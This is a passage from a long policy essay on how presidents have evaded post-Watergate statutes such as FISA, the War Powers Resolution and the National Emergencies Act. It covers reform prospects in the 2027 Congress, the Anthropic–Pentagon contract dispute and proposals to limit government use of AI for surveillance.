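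The administration has also avoided a ruling by withdrawing the order under challenge. Early in 2025 the budget office issued a memo ordering a freeze on a wide range of grants and loans, which it later withdrew. In 2026 the D.C. Circuit lifted a judge's block on the freeze because the withdrawal had left nothing to decide, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*. But another judge let 15 of 18 claims over mass cancellations of foreign aid contracts and grants go ahead, as Law360's *Trump Admin Can't Dodge Claims Over Slashed Foreign Aid* reports.

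### Emergencies that do not end

Many laws give the president extra powers that can be used only after the president declares a national emergency. Franklin Roosevelt declared one in March 1933 to close the banks, and the United States then remained in a state of emergency for 43 years, as Ong (2019) recounts in *Emergency Wars*, a history thesis. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the old emergencies and made new ones lapse after a year unless the president renewed them, but it did not define an emergency. Ong argues that the bill's sponsors, in negotiations with the Ford administration, accepted procedural changes that seemed minor but proved very important.

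Congress could originally cancel an emergency by concurrent resolution, under rules that guaranteed a vote and prevented a filibuster. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026) describes how *Chadha* invalidated this method. In 1985 Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Both chambers voted twice in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a wall on the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions and the emergency continued.

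In 2025 Trump declared further emergencies and put tariffs on almost all imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. No president had used it for tariffs before. Under the National Emergencies Act, any member of Congress could force a vote on ending these emergencies within a set number of days, so House Republican leaders changed how the House counted days. In April 2025 the House resolved that, for this law and these tariffs, no day through September 30 was a "calendar day", and in September it extended the period. While days were not being counted, the deadline for a House vote could not arrive (Molly Nixon, 2026, *Congress Is Weak by Choice. Can It Change?*).

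In *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*, the National Taxpayers Union urged members not to do this again. Speaker Mike Johnson wanted to do it, and told reporters in February 2026 that the House should allow "a bit more runway" for the president and the courts to work things out, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that both chambers had voted by late that month to overturn the tariffs on Canada, but neither had the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

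The Supreme Court ended the tariffs instead. On February 20, 2026, it held 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) summarizes the opinions. In a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts found it "telling" that no president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs between 1977 and 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh replied in dissent that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate trade, and that a court had interpreted the same words to allow some tariffs two years before Congress reused them in IEEPA.

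Trump ended the emergency tariffs and on the same day imposed new ones under a trade law that caps them at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. This was a real limit, but it did not come from the National Emergencies Act. The Court interpreted the economic powers law and left the emergencies themselves in place. The Cuba emergency stayed in force after Trump removed its tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

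Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately about what would have followed if Trump had won. He warned that a power the courts find in a doubtful law may be "almost impossible for Congress to retrieve" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). *Delegation Running Ratchet*, a law review article, examines the same problem. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026), a bill from June 2026, would end each emergency unless Congress passed a law to renew it. This would shift the burden to the president's side, because opponents of an emergency would only have to stop a bill from passing, as opponents of Section 702 did that same month.

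### A prosecutor the president could not fire

Congress passed the Ethics in Government Act of 1978 in direct response to the firing of Cox. When an attorney general found reason to investigate a senior official further, a panel of three judges appointed an outside prosecutor, later called an independent counsel. Only the attorney general could remove this prosecutor, and only for a good reason. Theodore Olson, a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel who was under investigation over his testimony to Congress, argued that the arrangement was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court upheld it 7 to 1 in *Morrison v. Olson* in 1988. Antonin Scalia dissented, arguing that prosecution is an executive power and that all executive power belongs to the president.

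The independent counsel law survived in court, but both parties were happy to let it expire in 1999. Bendavid reports that the Clinton administration had faced seven independent counsel investigations, many of which lasted for years or concerned minor allegations. Goldsmith told Harvard Law Today that by the time the law expired, most people thought it had made prosecutors too independent and not accountable enough. Attorneys general now appoint special counsels under Justice Department regulations, which he thinks worked "decently well" in the Mueller investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign.

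The independent counsel law probably worried presidents more than any of the other reforms, which is part of why it ended. Republicans resented it under Reagan, and Democrats came to resent it under Clinton. Congress could pass a new version, but Roberts's reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* is much closer to Scalia's dissent in *Morrison* than to the majority opinion.

### Who may look at personal records

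The Privacy Act requires an agency to get a person's consent before releasing that person's records, except to the agency's own employees who need them to do their jobs. In 2025 Trump's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE, sought access to databases across the government, and unions sued several agencies.

A federal judge in Maryland found that giving the team access to identifiable Social Security records probably violated the act, because the government had not shown why the team needed them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the team access while the case continued. Its brief order did not explain how to read the exception. If "need" covers whatever task the president assigns, the act does little to stop a president from searching the government's files, since the White House can place its people inside an agency and assign them the task.

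The remedies are weak too. People can claim damages only for intentional or willful violations that cost them money. The act does not provide for court orders to stop improper sharing, so challengers have to use the same general law on agency conduct that the aid groups used. A ruling that comes a year later also cannot undo what people have already learned from the records or recover every copy.

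### Seven ways round

The table shows the main ways presidents have escaped each of the seven laws. A dash means the route has not mattered much for that law.

| Law | Narrow reading | Secrecy | Device lost in court | No one able to sue | Enforcer removed | Help from Congress | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | "Hostilities" | – | Removal clause, 1983 | Every suit over the 60 days failed | – | 18 more months in Lebanon, 1983 | – |
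| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) | "Relevant" records | Warrantless program, 2001–05 | – | *Clapper*, 2013 | – | New laws in 2007 and 2008 | – |
| Inspector General Act | "All" records, 2015 | – | – | Inspectors could sue, but not get their jobs back | 2020 and 2025 | – | – |
| Impoundment Control Act | The 45-day hold | Ukraine aid, 2019 | Veto over delays, 1983 | Unsettled since 2025 | – | – | – |
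| National Emergencies Act and IEEPA | "Regulate" (the Court rejected this in 2026) | – | Cancelling clause, 1983 | – | – | House stopped counting days, 2025 | – |
| Privacy Act | "Need" for a record | – | – | Damages only for financial loss | – | – | – |
| Independent counsel law | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1999 |

Presidents most often get around these laws by reading a key term in their favor, probably because that is the easiest way. It takes one willing lawyer, and the reading stands until a judge rejects it. The rule on standing helps by keeping cases from being decided. No case has reached a decision on the meaning of "hostilities", so the executive branch has interpreted the word to suit its needs for fifty years. Courts rejected its reading of "regulate" after about a year.

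Presidents have hidden violations or openly defied these laws less often than they have reinterpreted them, and they have done so where the text was harder to reinterpret. FISA's "exclusive means" clause was hard to interpret away, so the Bush administration hid its warrantless surveillance. The requirement to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general was just as plain, and Trump ignored it. Clearer drafting may therefore change how a president breaks a law more than whether he does. That still has some value, because hiding a program or openly breaking a rule carries risks that relying on a legal memo does not.

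Congress appears in the table surprisingly often, given that these laws were meant to protect it. In 1983 and 2008 it approved what a president was already doing, and in 2025 the House suspended its own voting rule. When a law expires, the executive can gain or lose power. Expiry removed a limit on the executive in 1999, but it took away an executive power when Section 702 ran out in 2026.

### What the lasting parts had in common

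Some parts of these laws changed what presidents did in 2025 and 2026. As far as outsiders know, the government still went to the FISA Court for wiretaps on people in the United States. Trump gave up the emergency tariffs. He sent Congress a report within 48 hours of attacking Iran, though he did not stop at 60 days.

In the tariff case, people outside the government had lost money, and the only dispute was over which court could hear them. Financial loss alone is not enough, since the foreign aid groups had lost far more than most importers and the Supreme Court still doubted their right to sue. A law that expressly named who could sue, and in which court, would have reduced that doubt, though Kagan thinks the Impoundment Control Act was already clear enough.

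FISA lasted for a different reason. Officials and phone companies want the legal protection that its court orders give them. A president who asks Congress to approve a war, by contrast, gains political cover at most and risks a refusal.

How well a law restrains a president also depends on who wins when Congress does nothing, as the lapse of Section 702 showed. The War Powers Resolution was meant to favor a war's opponents in the same way, but nobody enforces its deadline. Such a default works only if someone outside the White House applies it.

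This is a small sample, and most of the recent tests involved one president. The features also overlap, so it is hard to say with confidence which of them restrained presidents. There is less evidence that precise wording and criminal penalties do so, though drafters often rely on them. FISA had both, and Bush's surveillance program went ahead anyway.

### Law or politics?

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that statutes like these could not have worked. In their view, Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little to control a modern executive, especially in a crisis. Congress writes limits full of vague terms and exceptions, and judges defer to the president in the most important cases. Posner and Vermeule think the real restraint on presidents is political. A president needs votes and popularity, and has to persuade people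 who can't check his claims, so he may accept limits voluntarily to be believed. They also think fears of dictatorship are overdone.

A lot of the history fits, including part of the tapes case, which people usually remember as a victory for law. Wehle and Garrity recount that Nixon at first maintained he could ignore the Supreme Court's order, and that his lawyer, James St. Clair, warned him this would mean impeachment and conviction. Republicans from Congress later told Nixon that he had fewer than half of the 34 senators he needed to stay in office, and he resigned.

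Bagenstos (2026) explains in *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* that courts seldom enforced spending law because Congress could do so more effectively. Agencies need a new budget every year, and Congress could punish one that ignored its wishes by cutting its money or adding restrictions. To avoid that, agency lawyers followed detailed rules, many of which GAO had worked out. The threat was political, as Posner and Vermeule would expect, but officials used legal rules to tell what would bring punishment. The system's obvious weakness is that a Congress loyal to the president may not want to punish anyone.

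The tariffs are hard for Posner and Vermeule to explain. The tariffs were Trump's central economic policy, and his party's leaders in the House had gone to great lengths to protect them. He still gave them up when the Supreme Court ruled that a statute did not allow them. Posner and Vermeule could answer that he had other trade laws to use and that he would have lost support by defying the Court. But if the public punishes presidents who disobey judges, then a statute that judges will enforce does restrain presidents, even if the penalty is ultimately political.

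Goldsmith took roughly the opposite view in *Power and Constraint* (2012), which examines the presidency after September 11. He argues that the journalists, government lawyers, inspectors general, judges and advocacy groups who watched the president together forced large changes in Bush's policies on detention, interrogation and surveillance. Many of them relied on tools that Congress had created or strengthened in the 1970s. In 2004, for example, the CIA's inspector general wrote a critical report on the agency's interrogations, and the American Civil Liberties Union later used the Freedom of Information Act to get much of it published. Goldsmith argues that by the time Obama took office, Congress and the courts had trimmed and approved so many of Bush's policies that Obama could keep them.

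The two sides disagree about what counts as success. Goldsmith counts it as a success when a secret program becomes public, loses its worst features and gains a proper legal basis. Someone who wanted the 1978 limits on wiretapping to hold would call the same events a failure. His account also fits the years he wrote about better than it fits 2025, because it depends on inspectors who are still in their jobs and lawyers whose resignations would embarrass the White House. Goldsmith seems to accept some of this. He told Harvard Law Today in 2022 that checks on the presidency ultimately depend on whom Americans elect and how hard they press other officials to resist abuses, which Posner and Vermeule would probably accept.

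Neither side can easily measure restraint that works, because when a lawyer tells a president that something is illegal and the president drops the idea, there is usually no lawsuit, leak or hearing. The table above lists only ways round the laws, so it makes them look worse than they are. A partial remedy is to take something a president clearly wanted to do and see what happened once a law forbade it. Impoundment is the best example. Nixon withheld nearly a fifth of the budget, but after the act passed, decades went by in which presidents did not try even a pocket rescission, although they disliked plenty of spending. Some of the credit belongs to the lawsuits and to Congress's yearly control of budgets.

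When presidents leave a power unused for decades, that is weaker evidence that a law restrained them if nobody knows whether they were tempted to use it. No president used IEEPA for tariffs for 48 years, but for most of that time presidents of both parties were trying to lower tariffs. Some of the restraint also never depended on a statute. One of Goldsmith's main examples is a policy limiting White House contacts with the Justice Department, which Goldsmith says every administration since Ford's had followed, though any president could have dropped it.

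This evidence supports a narrower version of Posner and Vermeule's argument than the one they made. A statute that only Congress can enforce does little to restrain a president whose party controls Congress. A statute restrains a president more when someone outside the leadership of both branches, such as an importer or a phone company, has a reason to insist on it. Law also shapes the politics that Posner and Vermeule emphasize. The officials who threatened to resign in 2004 were objecting to an illegal program, and it is hard to imagine them threatening to resign over one that was merely unwise.

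### Were the limits wrong in the first place?

Defenders of presidential power complain instead that these laws restrained presidents too much. The classic statement of this view is the 1987 minority report from the congressional inquiry into the Iran-Contra affair, in which Reagan's aides secretly sold arms to Iran and used the profits to fund rebels in Nicaragua. Dick Cheney, then a congressman, was its leading author, and James McClure, who had accused Frank Church of betraying CIA agents, also signed it. The minority argued that the Constitution gives the president the main role in foreign policy, that Congress had overreached since Vietnam, and that courts should strike down laws that interfere with the core of the president's role. In December 2005, days after the New York Times revealed the warrantless surveillance program, Cheney, by then vice president, recommended the report to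 journalists who asked about his view of presidential power.

The argument that the Constitution bars Congress from limiting the president in these ways has done best on the power to fire officials. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Morrison* but moved much closer to it in *Slaughter*. The argument has been weakest on money. Judges repeatedly ruled against Nixon's constitutional claim, and in 2026 Roberts described tariffs as part of Congress's core power of the purse. The question is still open on war, though presidents' lawyers would have less need to redefine "hostilities" if they were confident that the 60-day limit was unconstitutional.

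Critics of the presidency tend to give too little attention to the claim that the limits did harm. Members of both parties came to agree that the independent counsel law did. FISA is a more serious example. In late August 2001, FBI officials told a criminal investigator that he could not join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped to hijack an airliner two weeks later. The officials were applying rules that had developed around FISA to keep intelligence work separate from criminal cases. The 9/11 Commission concluded that they had misunderstood the rules, which did not bar the investigator from the search.

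So the statute did not require the mistake, but rules that trained officials misread in an emergency still do harm. Congress openly loosened this part of FISA within weeks of the attacks, while the administration was setting up its secret program. Beyond cases like this, the harms of such laws are as hard to measure as the benefits, because nobody can count the useful operations or the abuses that cautious officials never proposed.

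## Why have later scandals produced so little, and is 2027 different?

Iran-Contra, the scandal that led to the minority report Cheney recommended to journalists, had much of what Congress needed for a second round of reform. Democrats won back the Senate in November 1986, the month the affair became public, so they controlled both chambers while they investigated it. Reagan's aides had kept money flowing to the Nicaraguan rebels after Congress cut off military aid to them. The White House had also told the intelligence committees nothing about the arms sales to Iran for months, although the 1980 law required it to keep the committees "fully and currently informed".

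Congress passed two modest laws in response to the Iran-Contra affair. In 1989 it gave the CIA a Senate-confirmed inspector general, and in 1991 it required presidents to approve covert operations in writing and in advance. The Senate had voted 71 to 19 in 1988 for a stronger bill, which would have required presidents to report every covert operation within 48 hours. That bill never became law, and the 1991 act requires only "timely" notice. George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier version of the act, and in December 1992 he pardoned six officials involved in the affair.

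In the Iran-Contra affair, Reagan's national security adviser testified that he had never told the president about the diversion of money to the Contra rebels, so Congress had nothing like the tapes that forced Nixon to resign. The aides had also broken existing rules, which made prosecution seem a more natural response than new laws. Still, Congress did create an independent inspector general for the CIA after the scandal, and in 2004 the holder of that post wrote the critical report on the agency's interrogations.

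Snowden's leaks also led to a law, the USA Freedom Act of 2015, but Congress had to vote then because existing surveillance powers were about to expire. It had no such deadline after Trump's first term.

### A reform package after Trump's first term

Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, introduced the Protecting Our Democracy Act in September 2020 and presented it as the successor to the post-Watergate laws. It would have repaired several of those laws. The House passed it on December 9, 2021, by 220 to 208. Adam Kinzinger of Illinois was the only Republican to vote for it.

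The table shows some of the main provisions and how Joe Biden's White House responded to each, mostly as Jurecic and Kent described it in March 2022.

| Subject | What the bill would have done | Biden White House | Result by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Let presidents fire them only for good cause | Objected | Congress required notice and reasons instead |
| Spending | Limit presidents' power to withhold or divert money | Objected to a similar measure | One-year version in a March 2022 spending law |
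| Emergencies | Give Congress more control over declared emergencies | Stayed quiet | No Senate vote |
| Subpoenas | Give Congress a clearer right to sue for documents and testimony | Skeptical | A Senate hearing, no vote |
| Justice Department | Give Congress logs of its contacts with the White House | Objected | No Senate vote |
| Pardons | Ban self-pardons and pardons given as bribes | Supported | No Senate vote |

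Democratic leaders in the Senate planned to split up the bill, hoping to win Republican votes for the separate pieces. Two pieces came close to passing. A committee approved a weaker version of the bill's protections for inspectors general with support from both parties, and Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, proposed ending every declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. Their sponsors tried to attach both to the annual defense bill in late 2021, but a dispute over that bill prevented a vote on either.

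Jurecic and Kent put much of the blame on the White House. Biden focused on infrastructure, social policy and voting rights, and his lawyers defended the powers of the presidency much as earlier administrations had. His advisers also expected Republicans to win at least one chamber in the 2022 midterms. A stronger right to enforce subpoenas would then have gone to Republicans who were already promising to investigate him.

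Democrats in Congress could have gone ahead without Biden, and had reason to, since the next president might be a Republican. But they were reluctant, as Levinson and Pildes's theory of party loyalty would predict. Republicans would also support few of the reforms that Biden would sign. He backed the limits on pardons, but Republican senators could hardly vote for those without seeming to condemn Trump. Lee, a Republican, had a proposal on emergencies, but the White House did nothing to help it.

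Jurecic and Kent compare Biden unfavorably with Ford and Carter, which is a little unfair, because the 1978 laws required Carter to give up little. Schiff's bill would have required Biden to give up much more, with almost nothing in return. His lawyers' constitutional objection to protecting inspectors general from being fired also looks stronger since *Trump v. Slaughter*.

House Democrats also launched the bill two months before a presidential election as a rebuke to Trump, which Jurecic and Kent think made it harder for Republicans to support even the parts they had once favored. They concluded that reforms had the best chance of passing if they drew little attention. Two reforms did pass this way in December 2022. The rule requiring notice and reasons for firing inspectors general was included in the defense bill, and a law on counting presidential votes was included in a spending bill.

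### The narrow law that passed

The vote-counting law was the Electoral Count Reform Act. After losing the 2020 election, Trump had pressed Vice President Mike Pence to reject some states' electoral votes when Congress met to count them on January 6, 2021. His lawyers relied on gaps in a badly written law from 1887. The new act states that the vice president's role in the count is purely ceremonial. An objection to a state's votes now needs the support of a fifth of each chamber, up from one member of each. A candidate can also take a dispute over a state's certified result to a panel of three federal judges, with a fast appeal to the Supreme Court.

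Susan Collins, a Republican, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat, led the group of senators who negotiated the Electoral Count Reform Act, and a Senate committee approved it by 14 to 1. It was a response to the gravest act of Trump's first term, yet it passed where Schiff's bill had failed. One reason is that it limited vice presidents and individual members of Congress and took almost no power from the president, so Biden had little to defend. Republicans also had a reason to want it, because Kamala Harris, a Democrat, would preside over the next count as vice president.

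That count, in January 2025, went smoothly, but it was an easy test because Harris had lost and conceded. The act does name a person with a strong motive to go to court, which is one of the features that seem to make a law last.

### The votes in the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The counts below come from ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three House races, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana, were still undecided on December 3, according to *Elections Have Consequences* (Beeton, 2026).

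| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats | 259 of 435 | 56 of 100 |
| Republican votes needed to pass an ordinary bill | 0 | 4, to end a filibuster |
| Votes needed to override a veto, if everyone votes | 290 | 67 |
| Republican votes needed to override | 31 | 11 |

If Democrats win all three remaining races, the House figure falls to 28. These figures assume that every Democrat votes yes, and each one who votes no raises the figure by one.

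The House majority elected in 1974 was large enough to override a veto in that chamber without any Republican votes, but the new one needs about 18 percent of House Republicans, or 31 members. A much larger share, nearly half of those voting, opposed Nixon on the War Powers Resolution in 1973, though the parties were much less disciplined then. The failed overrides of January 2026 each drew more than 20 House Republicans, not far short of the 31 needed.

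A veto override looks harder in the Senate. Four Republicans sided with the Democrats in the votes on the Iran war in June and September 2026. Four Republican votes would be enough to end a filibuster in the new Senate, but overriding a veto would take almost three times as many.

Trump may not veto some bills. Dorf (2026), in *What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?*, points out that Trump let a bipartisan housing bill become law without his signature in 2026 and has offered to work with Democrats on capping credit card interest. Dorf also thinks a weakened president in his last two years might lose enough Republican support for Congress to override his vetoes on a few matters. Limits on Trump's own powers seem unlikely to be among the first of these.

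Reformers already have proposals, so a lack of drafts is not the obstacle. In October the Washington Post reported that House Democrats were writing bills on emergency powers and that lawyers were working out how to protect the Justice Department from presidential pressure, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Are Making Plans to Clean Up Government* (2026). That same month, the Brennan Center published Weiser's (2026) package of proposals, *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power*. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, urged Congress after the election to use its opportunity to start limiting those powers.

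These plans have to compete with other priorities for time. House Democrats' leader, Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, told an interviewer, "We ran on affordability, we won on affordability". *Democrats Map Out Agenda Focused on Affordability* (Rainey, 2026) lists four bills planned for the first 100 hours. Two concern health care, one would undo Trump's tariffs and restore Congress's authority over trade, and one would call on him to end the Iran war or seek approval for it. The last two bear on presidential power, though the tariff bill was probably included because of prices. Some reformers want the early effort to go to other issues. *Watchdog urges new House majority to pass H.R. 1 democracy bill* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that Fred Wertheimer, a veteran campaigner on money in politics, is pressing for a bill on campaign finance, voting rights and redistricting.

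The Watergate-era years most like 2027 are therefore 1973 and 1974, when Congress faced a hostile president and relied on hearings and the budget. Congress passed the surveillance and inspector general laws in 1978, under a president who agreed to them. If that pattern holds, the reform bills now being prepared would have their best chance in 2029, provided voters elect a president willing to sign them. Biden's record shows that a Democrat would not necessarily be willing.

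### What Congress can do without a signature

Congress needs no one's permission to investigate. The Supreme Court held in 1927 that it can inquire into anything it might legislate about, as the New York Times notes in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Will Congress Finally Rein in the Presidency?* (2026). The administration now has a new argument against such inquiries. *Trump v. United States* (2024), which gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution, described some presidential powers as "conclusive and preclusive", meaning that Congress cannot regulate them. In *Congressional Oversight after Trump v. United States*, Manners-Weber (2026) reasons that limits on what Congress can regulate also limit what it can investigate, and expects the executive branch to use the ruling aggressively.

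Congress's weak point is enforcing its subpoenas. If an official ignores one, Congress can vote to hold the official in contempt, but Trump's Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Dorf notes that Trump could also promise a pardon. A statute lets the Senate's lawyers ask a court to enforce its subpoenas, but it exempts executive officials acting in their official capacity. The House has no such statute, and its right to sue is unsettled.

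The Senate's power does reach private companies. That could help an inquiry into how agencies use AI, because the companies that supply the systems hold their own contracts and records. The Church Committee learned much about SHAMROCK by questioning the telegraph companies.

Congress can also sometimes sue over the president's conduct. In 2020 an appeals court ruled that the House could challenge Trump's spending on the border wall as a violation of the Constitution's rule that only Congress can appropriate money, but not as a breach of a statute. The Supreme Court later vacated the decision as moot, but Dorf expects courts to follow its reasoning anyway. If so, a chamber suing over the Iran war would have a better chance than one suing over the firing of inspectors general, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, while the limits on firing inspectors general, like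 most of the Watergate-era limits, exist only in statutes.

Control over funding gives Congress more leverage, because either chamber can refuse to pass the yearly funding that agencies need. Majorities can also attach terms to a bill the president wants, so that the president can't veto the terms without losing the rest of the bill. But voters may blame Congress if the government shuts down.

A special budget procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass some bills by a simple majority, without a filibuster, so 56 votes would be enough. The president could still veto the bill, and the parliamentarian, the Senate's rules adviser, might rule that limits on tariffs or the Iran war do not belong in a budget bill. Democrats also already plan to use reconciliation to restore health care money. Senator Tim Kaine, who will chair the Budget Committee, told reporters that this bill would come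 together in March or April, Beeton reports.

The easiest change to make is to the House's own rules. Molly Nixon described how the House stopped counting calendar days in 2025 to avoid votes on Trump's tariffs. A new majority can count them as usual without the consent of the Senate or the president.

### Has AI supplied a scandal?

The public is already worried about AI, though mostly about things other than power grabs. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. A September poll by Quinnipiac University found 73 percent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Candidates in the midterm campaign talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale.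 None of this measures fear that the government will use AI against its own citizens, so a lawmaker could read these results as support for regulating AI companies without considering limits on the president.

The event in 2026 closest to that fear was a contract dispute. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept that language, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the court's opinion. Anthropic refused on February 26.

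On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The company also lost a contract worth an estimated $200 million. Its rival OpenAI had reached an agreement with the Pentagon hours before the attack on Iran.

The Pentagon argues that a military cannot rely on a tool whose maker has built in restrictions and disagrees with it about what the tool may do. Its officials say that if a use is lawful, the decision belongs to the government. This argument has some force, because voters can remove a president but nobody elects the head of an AI company. On September 25, a D.C. Circuit panel ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon, holding that it "had ample support for its conclusion" that Claude was a risk.

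Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its public opposition to those two uses and had stretched a law meant for other dangers. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, agreed about the law, writing that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. In a case over a parallel designation, Judge Rita Lin had ruled against the government in August. She found that it had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no reason to believe the company would sabotage its own system. Her ruling was still in effect when the appeals court ruled for the government.

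The two courts considered separate designations, so both can be right about the law each applied. Even if the Pentagon was entitled to change suppliers, it did not have to brand the old one a security risk, and Lin and Henderson are more persuasive on this point. The phrase "any lawful use" also constrains the government less than it seems to, since one lawyer's opinion was enough to start the NSA's secret program in 2001. A company that insists on its own prohibition does not have to trust such advice.

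But a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard when the government can buy elsewhere. In September the Defense Department said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The telegraph companies of 1945 had more leverage, because nobody else carried the telegrams, but they still gave in after some assurances.

The dispute has no identified victim because it concerned what the government might do with AI. Nobody has produced evidence that the Pentagon used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, or planned to. The Church Committee, by contrast, had evidence of surveillance that had already happened, including letters the government had opened, index cards with people's names, and the recording sent to Martin Luther King.

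Early in the war with Iran, American forces hit a school in the city of Minab and killed 156 people, 120 of them children, according to Amnesty International. The military was choosing targets with the help of Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir that reportedly ran Claude at the time. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part, and that if it had, the use would not have broken the company's rules.

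Nobody outside the government can yet say how much AI had to do with the deaths, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. If old intelligence put the school on a target list, the strike could have happened without AI. The strike is also a different kind of wrong from a power grab, because the victims were foreigners in a war, but that alone would not stop it from moving Congress to act. The victims of the Cambodia bombing were foreigners too, and senators were angry in 1973 because the Pentagon had sent them false records. If the new committees find that officials have concealed what they know about Minab, it could become a scandal about secrecy and only partly about AI.

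### Writing the law before the scandal

Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for drafting AI laws now that would still work under a hostile president, and cites the dispute with Anthropic as a reason. It notes that Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in his first week back in office. Reagan likewise revoked Carter's order on intelligence in 1981. The article acknowledges that Congress passes few laws but argues that a major AI incident could break the deadlock. Its example is the pandemic, when it says both parties passed a rescue plan and an infrastructure law. The infrastructure law did have support from both parties, but no Republican voted for the rescue plan.

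The 1970s offer better evidence. The War Powers Resolution, FISA and the Senate Intelligence Committee all grew out of proposals that Congress had earlier failed to pass. Serious work on the charter for the intelligence agencies began only after the Church Committee had reported, and time ran out before Congress passed it.

An early draft also leaves time to fix mistakes. Members of Congress no longer had that time when they voted on Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution.

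Preparation was probably less effective than these cases suggest, because people remember the old drafts that became law and forget the many that did not. Schiff's bill was ready in 2020, and his party had a scandal to respond to, a majority in each chamber and the presidency, but most of the bill still failed. A draft about AI may also be out of date by the time anyone needs it.

A crisis can also help pass existing proposals to expand executive power. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and it included surveillance powers the Justice Department had wanted for years. If the first major AI emergency is a cyberattack by a foreign government, the bill that is ready may be one that gives the president more power over AI.

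## What does the record suggest for laws against AI-enabled power grabs?

To stay in power unlawfully, a president would need to know who was likely to resist and have people willing to act against them. AI could help with both.

Government agencies already hold or can buy enormous amounts of data about Americans, but until recently somebody had to read it, which limited how many people the FBI could watch in the 1960s. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department attorney, thinks this limit is disappearing. His paper *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's AI system, which lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000.

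AI systems could also replace officials and soldiers who might refuse an illegal order. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, point out that human officials have reasons to refuse, because the law protects them if they do, a later administration might prosecute them if they obey, and they have consciences. An AI system has none of these reasons unless someone builds them in.

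Much of the threat of AI-enabled power grabs is still hypothetical. In early 2025 Trump's cost-cutting team, DOGE, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them the chance to resign. Rozenshtein argues that the same software could rate employees' loyalty, but he gives no evidence that anyone has used it that way.

### The bills in Congress

The Government Surveillance Reform Act would limit the data available to AI. Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren and Republican senators Mike Lee and Cynthia Lummis introduced it on March 12, 2026, and members of both parties introduced a House version. By June the House bill had not moved past referral to committee, according to BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service.

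One gap the bill would close predates today's AI. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over records of where a customer has been. Agencies reason that they can still buy similar records from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and no court has decided whether they are right. In March 2026, FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau buys Americans' data and would not deny that this includes their locations, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026).

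The House text, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 7901* (2026), would forbid federal law enforcement agencies to buy such data, get it from another agency or a state police force that had bought it, or use it as evidence. It exempts background checks that a person has agreed to and some information that people have made public themselves.

The bill would also renew Section 702 for four years with a warrant rule. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), would let an official search the database for an American but generally not read the resulting messages without a court order, the person's consent or an emergency. If software ran the search, the agency would have to record which employee was responsible.

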